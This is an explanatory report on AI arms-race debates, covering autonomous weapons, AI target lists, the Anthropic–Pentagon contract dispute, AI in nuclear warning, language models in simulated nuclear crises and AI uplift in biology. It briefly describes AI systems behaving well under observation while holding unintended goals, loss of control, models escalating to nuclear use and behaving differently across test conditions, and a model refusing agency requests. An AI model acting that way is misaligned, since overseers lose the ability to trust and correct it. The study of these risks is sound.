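# Weapons, cyber-attack and loss of human control as the main threats from AI, and whether an AI arms race should be permitted

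## What an AI arms race is, and what it would mean to permit one

Governments and companies are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians, journalists and researchers often call this competition an arms race. The main states competing are the United States and China. Official discussion of the dangers is mostly about AI in weapons, AI in cyber-attacks, and loss of control, where people cannot direct, correct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that ability.

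These threats differ in who or what causes the harm. In a cyber-attack or an attack with weapons, a person, group or government uses AI to help do deliberate damage. Under loss of control, the system itself acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it, and harm can occur without anyone wanting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, similarly classes cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction.

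An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other. The naval race between Britain and Germany is a standard example. Germany began enlarging its fleet quickly in the late 1890s. Britain was alarmed and built more battleships, including the new and very costly Dreadnought type. Germany then built its own Dreadnoughts, and the race continued until the two countries went to war in 1914.

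Many such races arise from a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, so both arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978. Ships that Germany might have wanted for its own protection, for example, looked like a threat to Britain. But making a rival less safe is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) takes this point from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, who sees the problem in how the rival responds. Both sides may end up spending more for the same balance of power, or with a more destructive kind of war. Glaser also thinks that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in turn, so calling something an arms race does not by itself show that a state should stay out of it.

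### The technology

General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives examples of what an agent might do, such as creating files, acting on websites or handing part of the job to other agents.

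Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers also use the word for the work of achieving this, which, according to the Singapore Consensus, currently tends to focus on behaviour. But a system could behave well while people are watching and still have goals its makers did not intend.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Many researchers now expect it within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every cognitive domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They also explain why it might follow AGI quickly: AI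 systems could take over part of the work of AI research, build better systems, and so speed up the next round. (The Trump administration also uses the word "superintelligence" for AI in general.)

### Three competitions

"The AI race" can mean that states are putting AI into their armed forces, that companies are competing to build frontier models, or that states are competing to reach superintelligence first. People switch between these meanings, often within one speech. For each competition, it helps to ask what the rivals are building up, against whom, and whether the competition has an end point.

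The military competition comes closest to the ordinary sense of an arms race. States are building up drones, targeting software and planning tools, and officials openly name their rivals. Robert Work, as US Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the new technologies as "aimed at ensuring a continued military edge over China and Russia" (Conn 2017, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a strategy for an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains" (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). When one side adds capabilities, the other responds, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson see no fixed endpoint to this competition (2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*).

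The commercial competition has more rivals. Ferguson counts around five companies, or a dozen at most, and perhaps only two that matter. They are competing to build up models, data centres and revenue. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that profit drives these companies, that the leading ones are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their performance. This seems right about their main business, but their customers include armed forces. Ferguson cites a *Financial Times* report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude model alongside Palantir's Maven software to analyse data for its operations in Iran. A company can therefore add to a state's military strength without regarding itself as an arms maker.

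Leads in this competition have been short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI did not disclose its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that whoever speeds up may cause competitors to speed up too. They acknowledge that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because they depend on factories, capital and know-how that rivals cannot easily copy.

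The contest for superintelligence is mainly between the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines how competition for AGI might affect international stability. Some writers think the winner could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Rendall and colleagues point out that even the possibility of such a lead could set off a security dilemma, in which a government hurries because it thinks its rival might get there first, and so gives the rival a reason to hurry too.

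Some American officials already talk in these terms. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is running the same race.

A state could conceivably win an AI race permanently, but Arbel and Tokson doubt it. Their argument depends on how fast self-improving AI would keep improving. If the returns grow exponentially, the first state to have such a system might stay ahead for good. If returns diminish, as they usually do in technology, or if progress comes to depend on chips and electricity, rivals catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. The leader could then make its win permanent only by using its temporary advantage to conquer or disable the other side, and few people who talk of winning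 the race say that this is what they mean.

### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre tested the military competition against a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. It requires two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and because of the rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put average historical growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent growth and in about three years at 25 per cent.

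The United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparable strength and entangled policies, but Scharre argues that military spending on AI is too low to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition".

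These figures are less conclusive than they seem, because Wallace's criterion is a rate of growth and 0.7 per cent is a share. Starting from that share, military AI spending could double within a year and raise the whole defence budget by less than 1 per cent, so a race confined to AI could go on for some time before it met Wallace's criterion. Deciding what to count is also difficult, as Scharre acknowledges. Conn reports that the Pentagon requested $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in the 2017 budget, more than twice the later estimate, presumably because the request covered much besides AI research.

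Scharre considers the competition dangerous but prefers to call it a security dilemma. He fears that states will automate to keep up with each other's speed until people can no longer control the fighting, and that armed forces will cut corners on testing. He also objects to the term "arms race" on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, makes the same comparison. This seems a good reason not to call the commercial competition an arms race, but a weaker reason to reject the term for the military competition, where states are putting AI into weapons.

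Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, objects on different grounds. She wrote in *Time* in 2023 that either side in a classic arms race could in theory get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, if its goals turn out to conflict with people's. Rushing could then be a losing move even for a selfish player. She compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that someone else might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully.

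In her argument, whether going slowly is best depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect the rest, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how the others respond. People can disagree about these things, and her argument does not show that going slowly is always best.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that companies and governments are racing and say so, but she distinguishes what they are doing from what would be in their interest. Chess champions can play chess as hard as they like, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. The distinction matters because "we have to win the race" is used to justify imposing risks on other people and giving up on negotiating with rivals, and it is a good justification only if going faster is really in the racers'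 interest.

The historian Niall Ferguson would keep the term "arms race"; a press version of his argument is titled *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026). He bases his case on a nuclear parallel, comparing the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The Trump administration has declared that it wants global AI dominance, China cannot get the most advanced chips, and Ferguson thinks China's resulting insecurity is rational.

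The nuclear parallel also bears on Grace's objection, though Ferguson does not use it that way. The superpowers raced even though nuclear war could have ruined them both, and together they came to hold more than 70,000 warheads. So a race can be a terrible idea for everyone in it and still be an arms race. The nuclear race had no counterpart to loss of control over AI, because a warhead has no goals of its own.

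The naval and nuclear arms races had no finishing line, so the lack of one is a weak reason not to call AI competition a race, though Arbel and Tokson are right that the word suggests one. Their more serious objection to the word is that when a government talks and spends as though it were in a race, it gives its rival evidence that a race is on, and so may help create the security dilemma it claims to be responding to.

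Scholars still disagree about whether to call AI competition an arms race. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov et al., 2026) collects essays against the term by diplomats, economists and a historian of strategy. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid, Lambach, Diehl et al., 2025) takes a middle position, that states have a mix of economic, security and status motives and leave chances for cooperation mostly unused. Broadly defined, an arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other. The military competition in AI fits this definition, but the commercial competition that supplies it does not. The contest for superintelligence would fit once two governments pursued it in earnest because of each other.

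### Who could permit a race

Permitting something means having the power to stop it and not using that power. No world authority has that power over states, so any restraint has to come from the states themselves. Scharre contrasts this with financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast.

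This makes it hard to say who is responsible for a race. In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for the field, included one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Dan Weld hoped no such race would happen, but the principle bothered him. He told Conn that a race requires two parties, and each can blame the other and insist that it is only making its own weapons more accurate.

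Whether to permit an AI arms race is therefore a question for those who control some part of it. A government can regulate the companies on its territory and decide what its armed forces buy. Treaty members can bind themselves on condition that the others do the same, provided they can verify that the others are keeping the agreement. A company can decide what to train and what to release. Inaction is also an answer to the question. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, which Ferguson reads as a deliberate choice.

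Permitting an AI arms race means that governments let companies and armed forces decide how fast and how far to develop AI. Governments may also remove obstacles to that development. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", called for cutting "red tape". Hegseth has openly accepted the risk of moving fast, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

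A government could instead keep competing with its rivals but forbid certain uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Asilomar principle on weapons fits this approach, as does a 2015 open letter, with over 20,000 signatures, that called for a ban on these weapons. Such rules constrain armies but place few limits on the makers of frontier models.

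An agreement to slow or pause AI would apply at an earlier stage, when the systems are being built. It could be a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of AI development for a set time or until conditions are met, or it could slow development without halting it. Companies would bear most of the burden, since they train the frontier models. Ferguson wants the superpowers to seek a détente based on AI arms control, and expects less competition between them to ease the competition between American companies too.

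A ban on superintelligence would prohibit one kind of system, however quickly anyone was developing it. States could accept the ban and still compete hard over drones, chips and less capable models. The ban is narrower than the position Ferguson places at one extreme of the American debate, held by people who want to stop all further AI development because they fear that superintelligence would threaten human extinction. But a ban needs a definition that can be applied to a system before it is finished, and a comparison with frogs and fieldmice does not provide one.

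## AI in weapons and in military decisions

Armed forces can put AI into weapons, into software that proposes targets, or into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and pass on launch orders. In each case, AI takes over some of the work that leads to an attack. The most important questions are which decisions people still make and whether they have the time and information to make them well.

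### Weapons that select their own targets

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches a video feed, finds a target and steers the drone into it. An autonomous weapon selects its own target after someone has decided where and when to activate it and what kind of thing it may attack. Its sensors scan the area, and its software compares what they detect with a stored description, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks. The person who activated it may not know in advance which particular target it will hit, or when.

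The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user does not choose the particular target or know the exact time and place of the strike.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator (DefenseScoop, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, there is no agreed international definition, and the American ones depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon can therefore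 be autonomous without containing any AI in the modern sense.

Some weapons are hard to classify. A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, and nobody chooses the victim. It fits the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, with weight as a very crude target profile, but the Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines.

A ship's automatic missile defence, such as the American Phalanx gun, fits both definitions. Its radar detects an incoming object, its software calculates from speed and course whether it is a threat, and in automatic mode the gun fires unless a sailor stops it. Few people object to this, because the gun fires at missiles, usually over open water, and the crew may have only seconds to react. The Pentagon exempts such supervised defences from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

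A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy detects radar signals and attacks their source without human approval, so it is autonomous under both definitions. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, and the Pentagon calls these semi-autonomous. The difference may be entirely in the software, so an inspector would not see it by looking at the weapon. This is a problem for the UN talks on an autonomous-weapons treaty.

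The hardest case is a list of targets that software draws up and an officer approves in seconds. Neither definition covers it, because a person makes the final choice, however little thought they give it. Yet that officer may exercise less judgement than a captain who switches on a missile defence in waters he knows to be empty of airliners. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring target lists under the rules, but the Pentagon would then have to decide where ordinary intelligence software ends and the weapon begins.

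### What the Pentagon's rules require

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" either. To develop an autonomous weapon, a military body must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The weapon must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level can vary by weapon.

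The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in American drone strikes. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic weapons across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command was Space Command in 2019.

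### How autonomous weapons fail, and where armies have used them

In 2012 the Pentagon listed possible causes of failure, including human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber-attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. An accident in the Iraq war shows how several can combine. In March 2003 the software of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew, who had little time to check, trusted the software and fired, killing both airmen.

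Automated weapons can also interact in ways that nobody planned. If two hostile states patrol a border with armed drones, each side's drones may respond to the other's faster than either side's officers can follow. Engineers cannot test this in advance, because neither state will share its software with the other. Misidentification has already killed people, but the risk from unplanned interactions is still inferred, mainly from crashes in automated financial markets.

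People remotely pilot most of the drones used in Ukraine, although the war is often cited as proof that the age of autonomous weapons has come. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties there, according to The Straits Times, but this figure covers drones of every kind. The pressure towards autonomy comes from jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that holds on to a target for the last stretch of the flight after the pilot has picked it. Because the pilot still chooses the target, these drones are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The makers of one Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, said in 2023 that it had also carried out small-scale attacks without a human operator. Outsiders would find this very hard to confirm, since the wreckage does not show who or what selected the target.

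### Software that recommends targets

Targeting software processes more material than any staff could review in full, such as intercepted calls, phone locations, satellite images and drone video. It searches for patterns that it associates with enemy fighters or equipment, scores each person or place, and produces a list. An analyst then checks the entries, a commander approves a strike, and a crew carries it out. People take part in most of these steps, but they mainly see what the software has selected.

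The best-known allegations concern Gaza. The Israeli military has itself described a system called the Gospel, which helps its staff produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, and that they sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts.

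If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer could check 180 names in an hour. The figures may also explain why checking breaks down. An officer who approves every name on a list that is right nine times in ten will usually be right, and will seldom learn when he was wrong. If he sees only the data that the software used, he may be unable to spot its errors even with more time. An army could meet a requirement for human approval in this way without preventing many mistakes.

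The 2026 reports concern American operations and general-purpose language models. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a March report in *The Washington Post* that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. This is consistent with the *Financial Times* report on Claude and the Maven software, so the use in Iran is better supported than the use in Venezuela. None of these reports establishes what the model contributed to any particular strike. It may have proposed targets or only summarised documents, which are morally very different uses.

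### Whether military AI spares lives

Supporters of military AI argue that human soldiers set a low standard. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people, with no autonomous weapon involved. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot could in principle behave better than a frightened soldier, because it does not need to shoot first to protect itself and does not act from anger or revenge. Software could check every proposed target against a list of hospitals, however tired the staff were. Unmanned weapons also put fewer of a country's own soldiers in danger.

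The benefit to soldiers is hard to dispute during a war, although a government that expects few losses may be more willing to start one. The benefit to civilians depends on how the army uses its new efficiency. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong people, but the army then carries out three times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by half. Better aim also does not protect an innocent person whom the software has wrongly picked as a target.

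Both sides in this argument could be right about different weapons. The claim that AI spares lives is strongest for a ship's missile defence, which shoots at an object and keeps the crew from being killed. It is much weaker for software that lists large numbers of suspected fighters in a city. To find out whether that software spares lives, researchers would need to compare total civilian deaths in similar operations with and without it, and armies hold most of the data.

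### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that makes an AI model can try to set its own limits on how the model is used. In negotiations over a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose and would not let a private supplier dictate how it operates, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic's restriction on weapons was stricter than American policy, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review.

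The talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. Days earlier he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, later found the two moves hard to reconcile, because using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security while the label treated it as a threat.

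The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. Lin blocked the designation under one of the laws, provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), attributes the different rulings to the different statutes. Lin read the statute in her case as requiring a hostile motive, but the majority in Washington held that the procurement law in its case required only a reasonable fear of unreliability. The government had shown that Claude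 once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought that the procurement law also required a hostile motive.

The Pentagon's worry is somewhat reasonable, since a commander cannot base plans on software that may refuse requests. But that is a reason to buy a different model, which Anthropic had not disputed the government's right to do. The designation also affects the company's dealings with military contractors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court the designation would discourage other AI developers from adopting safeguards.

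Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands for now. Neither court has been asked whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, which was the safety question behind the dispute.

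### AI in nuclear warning and command

A nuclear launch in response to an attack begins with satellites and radars that detect incoming missiles. Computers process the signals, officers judge whether the attack is real, a leader decides what to do, and crews carry out the order. All this may have to happen within minutes. AI could take over work at any of these steps.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. He was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Better software might have avoided the mistake, but no software can learn from records of real nuclear attacks on a nuclear power, because there have been none. Petrov drew on a general understanding of what the Americans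 would plausibly do. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp by intuition, though they allow that delegating decisions to AI could also make those decisions more rational.

They cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The Soviet Union built this system, also called Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, someone had to activate it in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, it gave a small crew in a bunker the power to launch. On this account, people still made the final decision, so the system is a precedent only for partial automation. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike still has a reason to want a system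 that can retaliate without them. Rendall and colleagues think that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it has no means of verification and covers only the decision itself. Either government could use AI to interpret warning data or draft options for its leader and still claim to be complying.

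According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the policy institute RAND judged in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if states built AI into the chain of nuclear decisions, or if AI gained unauthorised access to the systems. An AI system that tells officers whether a radar signal is a missile would be part of that chain even if it could not launch weapons, and a leader with ten minutes to act may have no way to question its assessment. A state could therefore comply fully with the Biden–Xi statement and still weaken the safeguards on which RAND based its finding.

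### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may one day take advice from language models, so it is useful to know what the models would advise. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers. He ran 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words, without numbering them by severity. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew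 of the change.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear move to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since the opponent stepped back after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

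GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated that far every time and won three-quarters of them. Payne suspects that its training, which rewards answers that human raters approve of, made it reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain, but he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model far more cautious than it was in games with a deadline.

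These results are weaker evidence about real crises than the headline figure suggests. Accidents could only make a crisis worse, and 86 per cent of the games had at least one, so the rules caused some of the escalation. The scenarios could also push players to escalate. The instructions for one included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted this as a reason to press on. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Payne reports that in an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

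Other experiments show how easily language models' answers change. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed what the models decided. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. These results count against any simple claim that language models are warlike, but they also make the models' advice hard to rely on, because a leader could not tell whether a recommendation came from the facts of the crisis or from the way an aide had typed the question.

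Payne's games differ from a real command system, in which the model would not hold the launch codes, officers would compare its output with other sources, and leaders would know that the deaths were real. Payne largely acknowledges this, writing that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions and calling his scenarios deliberately artificial. The games therefore do not contradict RAND's finding about existing safeguards. They are relevant to cases where a model advises people who are short of time, but evidence is missing on how those people would respond to the advice. A more informative experiment would put officers through the same crisis with and without a model's advice, and count how often they followed the advice when it was wrong.

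## AI as help in making biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical attacks rank high on most official lists of the dangers of AI. Policy papers usually count them under "weapons", although the AI is not part of the weapon and only advises the people who make and release the germ, toxin or chemical. Governments probably use this category because they already have treaties and agencies for such weapons.

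The worry is about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as textbooks and search engines. A model can contain a great deal of information about viruses and still give little uplift if its user could easily have found the same information online. The person's initial chance of success also matters, because if a model doubles it from one in a million to two in a million, success is still very unlikely.

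### Who could gain from AI

Successful biological attacks are rare, partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will close this gap between motive and ability because it "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Helping novices in this way would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack.

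A state programme already has laboratories, materials and trained staff, so AI would mainly speed up its work and perhaps help it design weapons that nobody has made before. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and thinks frontier models could accelerate them.

Trained people can also fail at biological attacks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and qualified scientists, but its attempts at such attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It did kill more than a dozen people with a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Most public research on how much AI would help people make these weapons concerns biology, so much less is known about chemical weapons.

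### What written tests show

Early studies found that language models gave people little help in planning a biological attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people and an exercise by RAND. Neither found a significant difference in how well people with and without language models planned an attack.

Later models do much better on written questions. The non-profit SecureBio wrote a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices using language models scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices scored only about half as high as the best models did alone, so they may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers.

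The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used eight sets of computer-based tasks. Overall, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies have raised similar concerns. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers contain public information and do not enable real harm. Even if the information is public, a novice may be unable to find, select and combine it without help. Whether the answers enable real harm depends on what people can do in a laboratory, which written tests do not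 measure.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests.

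The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques. They had to work out which supplies they needed and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

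The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily have arisen by chance. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

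Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The group with language models also got further through the intermediate steps. These results are reasons to suspect modest uplift, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

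The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to finish. With the completion rates they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems right.

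Experts had predicted more uplift than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12 per cent completion with the internet and 27 per cent with language models. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

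It is hard to apply the trial to a real attempt. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real novice would face more obstacles. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture for advice. A determined person with a newer model might get more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

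### Whether information or hands-on skill is the bottleneck

Better models should help novices a lot if novices fail mainly because they lack information, but will help less if they fail because they lack practical skill and judgement.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research and planning, but that most of the later work is physical and needs equipment, materials and judgement that comes from years of practice. Every step must also succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of completing them all is below 1 per cent.

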